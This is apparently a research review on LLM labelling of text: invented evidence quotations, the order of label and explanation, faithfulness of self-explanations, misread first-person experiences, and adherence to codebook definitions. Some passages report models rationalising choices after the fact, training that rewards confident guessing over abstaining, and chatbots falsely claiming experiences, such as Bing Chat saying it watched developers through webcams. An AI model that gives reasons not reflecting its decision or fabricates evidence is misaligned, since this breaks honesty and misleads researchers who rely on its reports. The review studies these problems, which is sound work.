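In one of Elbakian and Carton's examples, GPT-4's evidence field agreed with its wrong label. GPT-4 had to judge the claim that gene expression hardly varies between genetically identical cells. The document contradicted the claim, but GPT-4 answered that the document contained no relevant information and then returned an empty list of evidence. When the researchers gave it the contradicting sentence, it chose the right label. The empty list was consistent with "no information", but it would look like a failed answer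 after a "yes".

*Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026) measured how the order of explanation and decision affects the decision itself. Three models made choices in an experiment on affordable housing with no explanation, with an explanation afterwards, or with an explanation first. The table gives the share of choices that matched those the same model made with no explanation.

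| Model | Choice, then explanation | Explanation, then choice |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 98.6% | 64.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 96.4% | 79.4% |
| Phi-4 14B | 79.4% | 70.3% |

An explanation written after a choice cannot change that choice, so the mismatches in the first column must come from the altered prompt or from chance. Writing the explanation first changed many more of Gemma's and Qwen's choices. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) likewise argues that asking for the conclusion first commits the model before it has written any reasoning. It cites Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), who found after-the-fact rationalisation in commercial models at rates of 7% to 13%.

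None of this shows that label-first prompts produce more invented quotations. Elbakian and Carton tested both orders but reported quotation failures only for evidence first. Even in that order, GPT-4 Turbo returned no valid quotation for 40% of the documents in a set of long scientific articles, so a label written first can't be the only cause. Putting the evidence first didn't improve the labels. GPT-4 was significantly more accurate with the label first on three of the five datasets, and Gemini 1.5 showed no significant difference between the orders.

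Putting the evidence first also has a risk, because an invented quotation then becomes part of the input for the label and may lead the model to choose the wrong label. The order of the fields may matter less for models that reason before they answer, since they can choose a label in their reasoning before they fill in either field.

Requiring a model to fill in an evidence field can also make it more likely to invent a quotation. *PhantomFill* (2026) tested this with inputs that did not contain the requested information. GPT-5.5 filled in a required sentiment label in all 20 trials, but it invented a customer quotation in none of 20 and wrote a disclaimer in that field instead. It could not write a disclaimer where it had to choose from a fixed list of labels. For a strong model, required fields may therefore cause more unjustified labels than invented quotations.

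A model may fill in a false detail even when it is allowed to leave the field blank. In *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, Niimi (2025) asked GPT-4.1 for 100 academic references and told it to leave any uncertain detail empty. Of the 100 records, 68 were partly wrong and 17 matched no known paper. The model had to recall these references from training, so we can infer little from this result about how often it would misquote a text in the prompt.

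### Do the stated reasons reflect the decision?

Even a genuine quotation may not have influenced the model's choice of label. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer, whereas Cossio writes about faithfulness to a source text.

Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, tested this on models that are now old, without looking inside them. In one test, they asked a model which words it needed to judge a film review, blacked out those words, and asked for a new judgement in a separate session. If the explanation was faithful, the model should no longer have been able to judge the review. In another, the model edited the review to reverse its own verdict, and the researchers checked whether the verdict changed. For film reviews, Mistral's word lists were more faithful than its edits, while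 the reverse was true for Llama 2. The results also varied by task, so the researchers advised against trusting such explanations in general.

A similar check would work on quotations. In the longer bus-line post, removing "Last Tuesday I missed my train because of it" should turn a yes into a no. An invented quotation cannot be removed because the post does not contain it. If the model chose the label before writing the quotation, the invented words cannot have been the reason for the label, because they were not in the input at that point.

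More recent evidence is more favourable to self-explanations. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), other models predicted a model's answers with and without its explanations. The explanations improved the predictions for every model tested, and for the best models they corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. However, *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that self-explanations are unlikely to reflect genuine introspection, and that existing tests of faithfulness rest on assumptions that don't hold for self-explanations.

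The quality of a model's evidence may also be related to whether its label is correct. *Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations* (2025) compared models' explanations with the evidence used by simple, transparent classifiers and found systematic differences between explanations for correct and incorrect labels. In Elbakian and Carton's test on personal attacks in Wikipedia comments, GPT-4's evidence scored 0.85 for overlap with human annotations when its label was right and 0.15 when it was wrong.

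Part of that gap probably exists because the annotators marked evidence only in comments that were attacks. When GPT-4 wrongly called a harmless comment an attack, anything it quoted would have scored zero. Those cases still show that a model can support a wrong label with words that are in the comment.

### What training rewards

Developers train and compare models with tests that often give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Şenol and colleagues summarise an argument by Kalai and colleagues (2025) that such grading rewards confident guessing. A guess with probability *p* of being right earns *p* points on average, while abstaining earns nothing. If tests deducted *c* points for a wrong answer, guessing would score better than abstaining only when *p* was greater than *c*/(1 + *c*), which is 50% for a penalty of one point.

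The same reasoning may apply to an evidence field. If the grader rewards a complete answer but doesn't search the text for the quotation, an invented quotation scores as high as a real one and higher than a blank. This is an inference, because the argument is about whole answers, not quotations.

A study from November 2026 shows how training can reward false statements when the final answer is right. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts each question several times, and training makes the attempts with higher rewards more likely. The reward often depends only on the final answer, but training affects the whole attempt, including the reasoning. If a model writes that Mount Everest is in Arizona, takes it back, and then correctly answers that Everest is the highest mountain, training reinforces the false statement along with the answer.

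Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, trained six open models on questions from TriviaQA, which covers general knowledge, and QuALITY, which covers articles and short books that the models had already trained on in an earlier stage. GPT-4.1 mini picked out false statements from reasoning that had led to correct answers and turned each into a multiple-choice question with the statement as one option. The researchers then compared how often the models chose the false statement before and after the training step that rewarded it. As a control, they did the same with false statements about questions that the models never trained on.

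Recall of the rewarded false statements rose by 4.83 percentage points on average, compared with 0.17 for the unrewarded ones. On TriviaQA, recall rose almost as much for statements that a model had retracted as for those it had not, with a difference of at most 0.18 points for any model. When the options included "None of the above", the models chose it 7.23 points less often after the false statement had earned a reward. Picking a statement from a list differs from writing it unprompted, but the models also became more likely to generate the rewarded statements.

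Atmakuru and Goyal tested recall of facts. They did not test whether the same process could reinforce invented quotations that accompany correct labels, as it might if a developer rewarded the labels and ignored the evidence. A model labelling a new post can't have memorised an invented quotation from that post in training, so it would need to have learned a general habit of inventing. The study gives little support for such a habit, because the models did not consistently become less likely to abstain on false statements that training had not rewarded.

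## Why does a model report an experience that the text does not contain?

No fixed wording marks a first-hand experience. Writers usually convey one with "I", vivid detail and emotion, but they use the same features when they quote other people, imagine situations, give advice and tell made-up stories. A model that relies on these features will find experiences in texts that report none. It may also make up an event that nothing in the text suggests. In the closest available studies, models explained a verdict about a text, and they relied on misleading features far more often than they cited features the text lacked.

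### Four ways to mistake a post for an experience

The label "contains personal experience" applies only if the author recounts, as true, an event they lived through. *Characterizing Narrative Content in Web-scale LLM Pretraining Data* (Johnson, Ash and colleagues, 2026) counts something as an event only if it happened at a particular point in time, to someone or something the reader can identify. Hypothetical, negated and future events do not qualify.

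Pronouns, vivid detail and emotion do not reliably show that a text describes a first-hand experience. Each version of the bus-line post below has at least two of these signs, but none describes such an experience.

| Confusion | Version of the post | Why the answer is no |
|---|---|---|
| Reported speech | The new bus line is often late. One rider told the council, "I waited forty minutes in the rain and I was in tears." | The rider lived through it, not the author |
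| Hypothetical | If I relied on the new bus line, I would be waiting forty minutes in the rain every morning, close to tears. | Nobody waited |
| General advice | Take an umbrella if you use the new bus line. You wait forty minutes, the rain gets into your shoes and you want to cry. | "You" means anyone, and the author recounts no particular journey |
| Fiction | Here is my entry for the council's story competition. I waited forty minutes in the rain, in tears, and then a bus with no driver pulled up. | The author made up the narrator and the wait |

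The reported-speech version contains the words that the model invented for the original post. If the model quoted them from this version, the quotation would be genuine, but the label would still be wrong.

To get this version right, a model has to keep track of who is speaking. *Classifying Unreliable Narrators with Large Language Models* (Brei, Henry and colleagues, 2025) tested a related skill on first-person texts from blogs, Reddit, hotel reviews and fiction. In one task, the model had to recognise when another character contradicts the narrator, or when narrators describe their own unreliable past and have not changed since. None of the six language models scored above 36 out of 100 on macro F1, a measure that gives rare and common answers equal weight. Readers with a background in English literature agreed well with each other on the same question. When a text had two or more characters,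 Mistral-7B was wrong more often than it was right. The task also requires a judgement about reliability, and these models are small or old, so the scores are only weak evidence that a second voice makes classification harder.

In the hypothetical version, only "if" and "would" show that nobody waited, and a short quotation can leave out both words. If the model quotes "waiting forty minutes in the rain" as its evidence, the quotation matches the text exactly but looks like part of an account of a real wait.

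The advice version is the most debatable of the four, because people often say "you" when they mean themselves, and a human coder might reasonably suspect that this author has stood at that stop. But the post doesn't say so, and vivid detail is common in text that describes nobody's experience. Johnson and colleagues scored about 3.7 million documents on twelve narrative features, using Dolma, an open collection of text for training language models. Tutorials scored high on concrete language and low on most other features.

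Fiction more closely resembles a genuine account. In the same data, creative writing, personal blogs, user reviews and comment sections all scored high on focalization, which measures how far a passage presents events through one character's perspective. In the story-competition version, only the first sentence shows that the narrator isn't the author. If a researcher splits posts into shorter passages before labelling them, the model may never receive that sentence.

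The signs also tend to occur together. Johnson and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.75 (the maximum is 1) between scores for focalization, emotion and thought across documents. A model that learned this pattern in training would often be right to treat strong emotion as a sign of a personal perspective, but would be wrong on posts like these four. This is an inference, because Johnson and colleagues studied the training text, not the behaviour of models trained on it.

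Each of the four versions mentions a wait in the rain, so a model that wrongly answers yes has misread whose wait it was or whether it happened. The original post mentions no such wait, so a model that says the author waited in the rain has made up the event. Both errors count as invented experiences, because neither kind of post reports a first-hand experience, but their causes probably differ. Complaints about buses often include a story about a bad journey, so a model could plausibly write one, especially if it has already answered yes.

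### Explanations that cite features the text lacks

In AI-text detection, a model decides whether a person or another model wrote a text. If it also explains its verdict, people can check whether the features it mentions are in the text.

Ji, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *I know myself better, but not really greatly*, tested six models: a larger and a smaller version each of GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Qwen2. They collected 1,000 texts by people and had each model write 1,000 more on matching topics. Each model then judged the texts, giving its answer before its explanation. Three of the researchers, all undergraduates in computer science, checked the explanations for a random sample of 100 texts from each source. They agreed closely on which explanations were wrong (0.84 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement).

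The team sorted the wrong explanations into three types. An explanation used inaccurate features if it relied on something vague or irrelevant, such as treating technical vocabulary as proof that a model wrote the text. It was a hallucination if it cited a feature that the text lacked or contradicted. Incorrect reasoning meant that the model identified a relevant feature but drew the wrong conclusion from it.

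Ji and colleagues give the breakdown for three of the six models. The table shows what share of each model's wrong explanations were hallucinations.

| Model | When the verdict was right | When the verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.2% | 10.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 6.1% | 18.9% |
| Qwen2-72B | 6.3% | 9.9% |

These percentages exclude correct explanations, so hallucinations were rarer overall than the table suggests. Ji and colleagues also count right and wrong explanations for 200 texts per model. GPT-4o, for example, gave 98 wrong explanations, 50 with a right verdict and 48 with a wrong one. If the percentages in the table apply to those counts, about 6 of GPT-4o's 200 explanations were hallucinations, along with about 15 of Llama's and 8 of Qwen's, or between 3% and 8% of each model's explanations. The paper's conclusion describes GPT-4o's hallucinations as frequent, but the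 data don't support singling it out.

All three models hallucinated more when their verdict was wrong. One possible reason is that they gave the verdict first and then had to justify it. Another is that a wrong verdict leaves fewer true features to cite. The study can't distinguish between these explanations.

"Hallucination" here also covers errors other than invention. In one example, a model called a short passage repetitive and cited repeated mentions of "gravitational waves" and "breakthrough". The passage mentions gravitational waves twice but uses "breakthrough" only once, so the model exaggerated something that was partly there. In another, a model missed the technical content that filled a passage about RNA interference and claimed that the passage lacked technical depth.

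Inaccurate features were far more common than hallucinations, and one example is close to a misread experience. A passage describes a man who speaks of hope with obvious sadness. The model classified the passage as human-written on the grounds that such emotional complexity is "deeply human". But the man's sadness is not evidence of who wrote the passage. Mistakes about logic or emotion made up 43.2% of GPT-4o's wrong explanations when its verdict was right, and 40.1% of Llama's when its verdict was wrong.

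Ji and colleagues repeated the test with "undecided" as a third answer and report that errors in the explanations fell by 13.3%, with fewer hallucinations. Part of the gain may reflect a change in the task, because the annotators could now also mark "undecided" as the correct answer. A yes-or-no question about personal experience doesn't offer that option for a post like the advice version.

### What "personal voice" shows

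Some of the same researchers later ran a much larger test. In *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts*, Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026) had 15 models judge 1,000 texts by people and 15,000 by models, and collected more than 233,000 verdicts with explanations. The average F1 score rose from 52.5% for models from 2024 and 2025 to 93.1% for models from 2026. Ji and colleagues tested models from the older group, so the hallucination rates they reported may be out of date. The newer study doesn't provide updated rates, because no human annotators checked its explanations against the texts.

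To see which features the explanations mentioned, Yuan and colleagues drew up eight groups of cues from earlier research and searched 840 explanations for words from each group. One group, "personal voice", covers personal pronouns, feelings, anecdotes and lived experience. According to the studies they reviewed, readers often associate personal expression with human authors and can mistake generated texts for human ones because of it. Yuan and colleagues give frequencies for four of the groups, but not for personal voice.

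In one case, Mixtral, an older model, generated a travel piece about the true essence of a city. When it later classified the same piece, it treated the sensory details and personal recollection as lived experience and labelled the text human-written. GPT-5.5 described the recollection as a decorative anecdote and correctly labelled the text machine-written.

The travel piece contains a recollection that its narrator presents as their own, so "contains personal experience" would be a fair label for it. Mixtral's mistake was to treat the recollection as something a real person had lived through, which is different from inventing an experience in the sense used here.

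The figures for another group of cues suggest that vivid detail can mislead a model in this way. The group "specificity and evidence" covers concrete details and examples. When Mixtral wrongly attributed a generated text to a person, 65.6% of its explanations mentioned such features, compared with 40.0% when it correctly identified a generated text. The difference ran in the same direction for the three other models that made both kinds of judgement:

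| Model | Generated text wrongly called human | Generated text correctly identified |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x22B | 65.6% | 40.0% |
| GPT-4o | 48.1% | 34.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 42.0% | 32.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 77.8% | 62.4% |

Some of these percentages are based on as few as 27 explanations. They also count every mention of a feature, whether or not the text has it. GPT-5.5 identified every generated text in the sample correctly, and 91.7% of its explanations mentioned specificity, but at least one of those mentions was about a lack of concrete examples. A search for "anecdote" has the same weakness, because it matches both "the text contains no anecdotes" and "the author shares an anecdote".

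### Narrative detection and story rating

Two other kinds of study are related to this problem, but neither measures it. *Zero-shot narrative detection in social messaging* (Fraile-Hernández, Peñas and Giedemann, 2026) asked models which political storylines a diplomat's tweet supports, such as "China is a benevolent power". Its "narratives" are these storylines rather than personal stories, but its results show how false labels can build up. The study ran four models five times each and combined the 20 answers in two ways. For English tweets, with only the storylines' titles in the prompt, accepting the labels that won a majority gave an F1 score of 0.598, while accepting every label that appeared in any run gave 0.394.

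Fraile-Hernández and colleagues attribute the drop to false positives, though they don't report a false-positive rate. Their explanation is plausible because each extra run is another chance for a false label.

In *Do Language Models Enjoy Their Own Stories?*, Chhun, Suchanek and Clavel (2024) had models rate short stories for qualities such as surprise and empathy and explain each rating. Crowd workers then checked 100 explanations from StableBeluga-13B, a small and now old model. The most common fault was "unsubstantiated claims", found in 31% of the explanations, which meant that the explanation did not refer explicitly to the story. Although the same prompt asked for an explanation, the model gave none for 40% of its ratings.

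The 31% does not measure how often explanations are invented, because an explanation that calls a character shallow without mentioning a scene may still be right about the character. The workers also agreed less about this fault than about any other (0.60, where 1 is perfect agreement). Vague explanations are hard to check for someone who labels posts. "The author describes a frustrating personal experience" could be a misreading, an invention or a correct summary, and a reader can't tell which from the sentence alone.

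None of these studies separates experiences a model made up from those it reported because it misread the text. To do that, researchers would need posts like the original bus-line complaint, which offers nothing to misread, alongside posts like the four variants. If the wrong answers were mostly on the variants, misreading would be the main cause. Many wrong answers on plain complaints would suggest that the model was making experiences up.

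### Models that claim experiences of their own

Chatbots sometimes speak as if they had lived through something. DeVrio, Cheng and colleagues (2025) collected 395 outputs from news stories, social media and research papers for *A Taxonomy of Linguistic Expressions That Contribute To Anthropomorphism of Language Technologies*. In one, Google's Gemini said it has conscious sensations "when I eat pizza". In another, Meta AI mentioned a nearly new portable air conditioner "that I never ended up using". Microsoft's Bing Chat claimed to have watched developers through their webcams a few times, "when I was curious or bored".

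DeVrio and colleagues picked these cases because someone had described the output as human-like or harmful, so the collection doesn't show how often models make such claims. Many of the examples also come from systems that newer ones have replaced.

Models learn from text written by people, and some of it consists of first-person accounts. These accounts do not dominate the text, at least in Dolma, although a common explanation for invented experiences assumes that they do. Johnson and colleagues found that the average document scored close to the minimum for focalization, emotion and thought, even though they had included extra narrative passages. High scores for perspective clustered in sources such as Reddit, books, blogs, reviews and comment sections. First-person accounts may still strongly influence chatbots, because a comment thread is more like a conversation than an encyclopedia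 article is. Johnson and colleagues did not test this, and Dolma may not be representative of the data behind commercial models.

An invented experience in classification resembles a model's claim to an experience of its own. In both cases, the model produces a plausible personal event that never happened or that its source doesn't report. But none of this evidence shows that a model prone to claiming experiences of its own is also prone to attributing them to authors.

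The closest link between a model claiming experiences of its own and finding experiences in a text comes from an example in Chhun and colleagues. When they asked a model to rate a story for empathy, it replied, "I could relate to the character's feelings of indifference towards the mirror". The model used a claim about itself as part of its reason for a score. But the prompt encouraged this kind of answer, because the researchers defined empathy by how well the reader understood the character's emotions. The reply also attributes no experience to the story's author. A better test would give several models the same posts and the same personal questions, and check whether the models that claim the most experiences also find the most in posts that contain none.

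## Do models follow the definitions they are given?

If a model labels quoted or hypothetical events as first-hand experiences, a researcher might write a stricter definition of "contains personal experience" that excludes reported speech, general advice and fiction. This helps only if the model applies the definition instead of the everyday meaning of the label's name. In experiments, models change their labels when the definition changes, but often by less than the new definition requires. Researchers have reached different conclusions about how closely models follow definitions, partly because they changed different things in the prompt.

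### Tests that swap, reorder or remove definitions

A correct label doesn't show whether the model relied on the definition or on the label's name. In 2024, Halterman and Keith proposed tests that separate the two, and several later studies adapted them. The main ones make these changes:

| Change to the prompt | What a model that follows the definitions would do |
|---|---|
| List the same categories in reverse or random order | Give the same labels as before |
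| Replace the label names with neutral ones, such as LABEL_1 | Choose the neutral name attached to the matching definition |
| Swap the names, so that each definition carries another label's name | Choose the swapped name |
| Add an arbitrary exclusion, such as any document that discusses an elephant | Reject the label only if the document mentions an elephant |

Halterman and Keith ran the tests on reports of political violence in Pakistan, using small open models. All four models changed some of their labels when the order of the categories changed. The two tested further, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral-7B, did worse when the categories had neutral or swapped names. Both also did poorly on the elephant test, in which a model had to answer correctly with and without the rule and with and without the elephant. That test is especially relevant to the label "contains personal experience", because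 a strict definition of it is mostly exclusions.

They also removed parts of the codebook one at a time. Most removals lowered Mistral-7B's score, but removing the definitions after the clarifications and examples were gone raised it. In another dataset, the model labelled a sentence supporting education funding as support for welfare, although the codebook explicitly excluded education from that label.

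*Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* applies the swapping test to three political datasets, with ten different rearrangements of the definitions for each. Mistral-7B rarely gave the label that the rearranged codebook required:

| Dataset | Followed the new definition | Kept the original label | Gave some other label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protests in the United States | 10.8% | 55.8% | 32.4% |
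| Political violence in Pakistan | 12.9% | 20.9% | 65.3% |
| Party manifestos | 3.2% | 30.3% | 57.9% |

The remaining answers were not valid labels. The large share of other labels suggests that the swap often confused the model, so keeping the original label was only part of the problem.

Training on human-labelled examples raised the share of answers that matched the original labels by 5 to 29 percentage points across two models and three datasets, but changed the share that followed the new definitions by between −4 and +2 points. Halterman and Keith had found that similar training raised Mistral-7B's F1 score on the Pakistan data from 0.53 to 0.82. Part of such a gain may come from the model learning how earlier coders labelled texts, which would not help if a researcher later revised the definitions.

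### Political events: better scores, unstable labels

*When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (He, Brandt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a fuller codebook makes models more accurate and also makes them follow its rules. The models had to classify what one political actor did to another, using 15 labels whose boundaries depend on more than the topic. For example, the correct label for an activist's hunger strike against the security forces is "threaten" when the activist announces it, "protest" when the activist carries it out, and "yield" when the activist ends it after negotiations.

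Four open models averaged a macro-F1 of 0.457 when given only the label names. Short definitions raised the average to 0.574. Adding examples and rules for difficult cases raised it to 0.633, and every model did best with this version. The gain was much smaller, from 0.893 to 0.914, when the researchers scored only whether an event was cooperation or conflict, a distinction that most people, and apparently most models, can make without a codebook.

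He and colleagues then reversed the order of the entries in the fullest codebook but left the definitions unchanged. On average, 21.2% of the labels changed in a subset of 312 examples. The models always took the top-scoring token, so random sampling did not cause the changes. Accuracy barely changed, from 0.619 to 0.625, because the reversal corrected about as many labels as it spoiled. A researcher who checked only accuracy would miss the problem, even though it could change a count of protests by country or month.

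Swapping the label names produced scores between 0.064 and 0.191, depending on the type of prompt. In one example, the codebook used the name "aid" for the definition of a threat. Given a report that North Korea had threatened to shell a Christmas tree, a model still answered "threaten". These scores probably exaggerate the problem, because the prompts contradicted themselves. The researchers renamed the codebook entries but left the original names in the instructions and some of the definitions.

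With neutral names, the models scored 0.566 using the short definitions and 0.519 using the fuller codebook. So even small models can match a text to a written definition when the label's name has no meaning. They have more difficulty when the name and the definition suggest different answers. He and colleagues tested only models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and larger models may behave differently.

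### Swapped and corrupted definitions on four tasks

*Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?* (Mohammadi, Vedula and colleagues, 2025) compared a general task with three more specialised ones. The general task was natural language inference, in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The specialised tasks were sorting posts by the aspect of mental well-being they concern, recognising hate speech, and checking claims against evidence.

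They scored the labels with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). For a yes-or-no label, the formula is:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP and TN are the numbers of correct yes and no answers, and FP and FN are the numbers of wrong yes and no answers. A perfect classifier has an MCC of 1, random guessing scores about 0, and a classifier that is always wrong scores −1. MCC is useful when one answer is rare. Suppose 10 of 100 posts contain a personal experience, and a model finds five of them but also wrongly labels five other posts as containing one. The model is right 90% of the time, but its MCC is only 0.44.

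The table shows each model's MCC when every label has its correct definition, followed by its average MCC across all the other possible ways of matching definitions to labels.

| Task | GPT-4 | Llama 3 | Phi-3 | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language inference | 0.83 → 0.74 | 0.42 → 0.34 | 0.24 → 0.23 | 0.51 → 0.48 |
| Mental well-being | 0.35 → 0.17 | 0.20 → 0.15 | 0.32 → 0.11 | 0.10 → 0.07 |
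| Hate speech | 0.42 → 0.27 | 0.21 → 0.17 | 0.20 → 0.06 | 0.05 → 0.05 |
| Fact-checking | 0.32 → 0.16 | 0.13 → 0.09 | 0.05 → 0.04 | 0.05 → 0.03 |

Mohammadi and colleagues interpret the drops to mean that models generally prioritize the supplied definitions. The inference results suggest otherwise, if the scores compare the models' answers with the original labels. With three equally common labels, a model that followed every wrong arrangement of the definitions perfectly would average −0.2 on the version of MCC for more than two labels. GPT-4 averaged 0.74, so it must have kept the labels' usual meanings most of the time.

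On the mental well-being task, a model that always followed the swapped definitions would score just below zero on average. GPT-4 scored 0.17, about halfway between that and its normal 0.35. It may have followed the swapped definitions more often on this task, but confusion could also have lowered its score.

The team also tested definitions that were wrong rather than swapped. A slightly wrong definition of "entailment" required the second sentence to be possibly true instead of necessarily true. A completely wrong definition might describe "contradiction" as a case where the second sentence must be true. On the inference task, GPT-4 declined to answer when the definitions were completely wrong. Llama 3 did answer, and its score fell from 0.36 to 0.08. Mistral-7B scored higher with slightly wrong definitions (0.48) than with correct ones (0.40), which is hard to explain if it was applying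 them closely.

On inference, all four models did best with no definition. Adding the experts' definitions lowered GPT-4's score from 0.86 to 0.80 and Mistral-7B's from 0.57 to 0.32. On mental well-being, a specialised task, the experts' definitions raised GPT-4's score from 0.41 to 0.46 but lowered Llama 3's from 0.29 to 0.16. When GPT-4 used definitions it had written itself from similar labelled posts, its score rose to 0.55.

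Small differences in these results mean little, because GPT-4 with the correct definitions of mental well-being scored 0.35, 0.38 and 0.46 in three parts of the study. The drop of 0.18 after swapping the definitions is larger than that variation, but the gain of 0.05 from the experts' definitions is not. All four models are also old.

### How many errors does a fuller prompt correct?

Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, asked a more practical question: if a model mislabels a text when given only the name of the label, how often does a fuller prompt correct the mistake? They call this the rescue rate:

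rescue rate = P(correct with the fuller prompt | wrong without it)

The study tested nine models, including GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V3 and several versions of Llama and Mistral, on five datasets of toxic or hateful messages. The messages came from Twitter, online games, news comments and forums, and each dataset had its own definition of what to flag. The study sampled 1,000 messages for each combination of model and dataset. Some prompts also included a definition, four labelled examples, or both.

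Overall, the fuller prompts corrected 34.8% of the errors (the rescue rate). This figure includes prompts with definitions borrowed from other datasets, so it doesn't isolate the effect of a good definition. The error counts for each model are consistent with eight fuller prompts per message, five of which had a borrowed definition.

The other results allow a rough estimate for the correct definition alone. Because the labels are yes or no, every changed label either corrects an error or creates one. Adding the correct definition changed 11.3% of the labels and raised average accuracy from 80.3% to 82.0%, so it must have corrected about 6.5% of all labels and made about 4.8% wrong. The models had initially mislabelled 19.7% of the messages, so the correct definition fixed about 33% of the errors (6.5 ÷ 19.7). The pooled figure is close to this estimate, but it doesn't show how many correct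 labels the definition made wrong.

Rescue rates ranged from 27.8% for Qwen 2.5 72B to 44.2% for Mistral Small 24B. Larger models did not always have higher rates, as Llama 3.1 8B (37.5%) did better than the 70B version (31.3%). A model can have a low rescue rate even if it follows definitions well. Qwen made the fewest errors initially, and these may have been harder to correct. Some "errors" may also be reasonable disagreements with the human labels, which a better prompt would not remove.

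Fuller prompts corrected fewer of the errors that models made with high confidence. The researchers asked each model to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. Fuller prompts corrected 51.8% of the errors made with a confidence of 60 to 70, but 20.8% of those made with a confidence above 90.

Correcting a model repeatedly in one conversation worked even less well. The team took a sample of errors from six of the models and gave each model labelled examples, then the correct definition, and finally a request to reconsider. After these steps, the models had corrected 18.7% of the errors, and 8.5% of the high-confidence ones. Each prompt included the model's earlier answers, which may have made it more likely to repeat them. Starting again with a fuller prompt seems to work better than repeatedly correcting the model in the same conversation.

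### Definition-specific familiarity

Casanova and colleagues suspected that a model performs better when its existing idea of a concept is close to the researcher's definition. To measure that closeness, they asked each model to explain in its own words what makes content toxic. Six programs then converted the explanation and the dataset's definition into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. The researchers averaged the similarity scores between the two and called the result definition-specific familiarity. For "contains personal experience", a model would score lower if its explanation covered any vivid story told with "I" but the definition required an event from the author's own life.

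Across 54 combinations of model and dataset, familiarity had a partial correlation of +0.41 with accuracy when the models had no definition. The correlation is partial because it controls for differences between the datasets, some of which were much harder than others. Familiarity accounts for about 17% (0.41²) of the variation in accuracy that remained. The models' ability to continue the datasets' messages from memory had no positive association with accuracy (−0.19).

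When the prompt included the correct definition, the correlation fell to +0.25 and was no longer statistically significant. A written definition may partly compensate for a poor match, but the drop could also be due to chance. The correlation doesn't prove that familiarity causes accuracy, because a more capable model may be better at both explaining and recognising toxicity.

### Wrong definitions and undiminished confidence

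The same message can be toxic under one definition and acceptable under another. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind AI Labels* (Casanova and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of one player telling another, "you are awful at this". A games company might flag the message as an insult, but it isn't hate speech, because it doesn't target anyone's race, religion or similar characteristic.

Casanova and colleagues gave models definitions from the wrong datasets to see how they handle unsuitable ones. The table shows four of the six. The third column shows how far models over-flagged or under-flagged messages, in percentage points.

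| Definition in the prompt | Accuracy | Too many (+) or too few (−) flagged | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.3% | not given | 87.0% |
| Correct | 82.0% | reference | 88.1% |
| Twitter hate speech (narrow) | 78.5% | −12.1 | 88.1% |
| Fox News hate speech (narrow) | 82.6% | −7.2 | 90.6% |
| General toxicity (broad) | 81.1% | +8.8 | 85.0% |
| Gaming toxicity (broad) | 76.4% | +13.1 | 88.5% |

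Models flagged fewer messages under the narrow definitions and more under the broad ones, so the definitions affected their answers. But their confidence scores were about the same as with the correct definition, so a researcher who pasted in the wrong one could not detect the mistake from the scores. This is not necessarily a fault in the model. It has no access to the definition the researcher intended, so its confidence can only reflect how well a message seems to fit the definition in the prompt.

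The borrowed Fox News definition appears to beat the correct ones by 0.6 points, but the comparison is unfair. The researchers could not test that definition as a "wrong" one on the Fox News comments, so its average leaves out one of the harder datasets.

### When detailed instructions help

The strongest evidence in favour of detailed definitions comes from experimental economics. In *Much Ado about Prompting*, Çelebi and Penczynski (2026) submitted about 703,000 classification requests to two OpenAI models, GPT 5.4 and GPT 5.4-nano, and two open models from Alibaba, Qwen 3.5 397B and Qwen 3.5 9B. They used codebooks that researchers had written for human coders.

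One task was to decide whether a player in an economic game had made a promise or was just talking. The other two were to judge how deeply players had reasoned about each other, one in a voting game and the other in coordination games. A player at level 0 ignores what others will do, a player at level 1 responds to level-0 players, and so on. In training, models learn what a promise is from ordinary language, but they are less likely to have learned this technical scale.

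The table shows how often the largest and smallest models, among those with known or expected sizes, agreed with the human label. The instructions were a single line, the codebook's full text, or the full text with its worked examples.

| Model and task | One line | Full text | Full text and examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4, promises | 73.2% | 74.2% | 88.2% |
| GPT 5.4, voting game | 47.4% | 81.3% | 84.0% |
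| GPT 5.4, coordination games | 49.6% | 81.0% | 81.7% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, promises | 64.1% | 63.3% | 78.5% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, voting game | 53.1% | 70.8% | 82.8% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, coordination games | 38.8% | 64.4% | 68.2% |

The article's headline result of 82–88% agreement is GPT 5.4's range in the last column. The article's conclusion gives that range for all four models, but the smaller ones scored as low as 68.2%.

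The full text raised GPT 5.4's agreement by more than 30 points on the strategic tasks but by one point on promises, where the examples added another 14. The promise codebook has 21 examples, compared with 13 and 5 for the other two tasks, so the number of examples may explain the difference just as well as the nature of the task does.

Other changes to the prompt mattered much less. Headings, bullet points and an instruction to act as an expert had no reliable effect. GPT 5.4 did not benefit from longer explanations once the full codebook was in the prompt. With a one-line instruction, having GPT 5.4 reason before answering raised its agreement on promises and coordination games but lowered it by 11.5 points on the voting game. With the full codebook, reasoning made no significant difference on any of the three tasks.

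Extra detail could hurt the smaller models. On the voting game, they did best with the full category definitions but little or none of the background on the game and the theory. On promises, the full text made no difference to Qwen 3.5 9B. Longer prompts did not always help large models either, as Qwen 3.5 397B fell from 70.5% to 66.2% on promises when given the full text.

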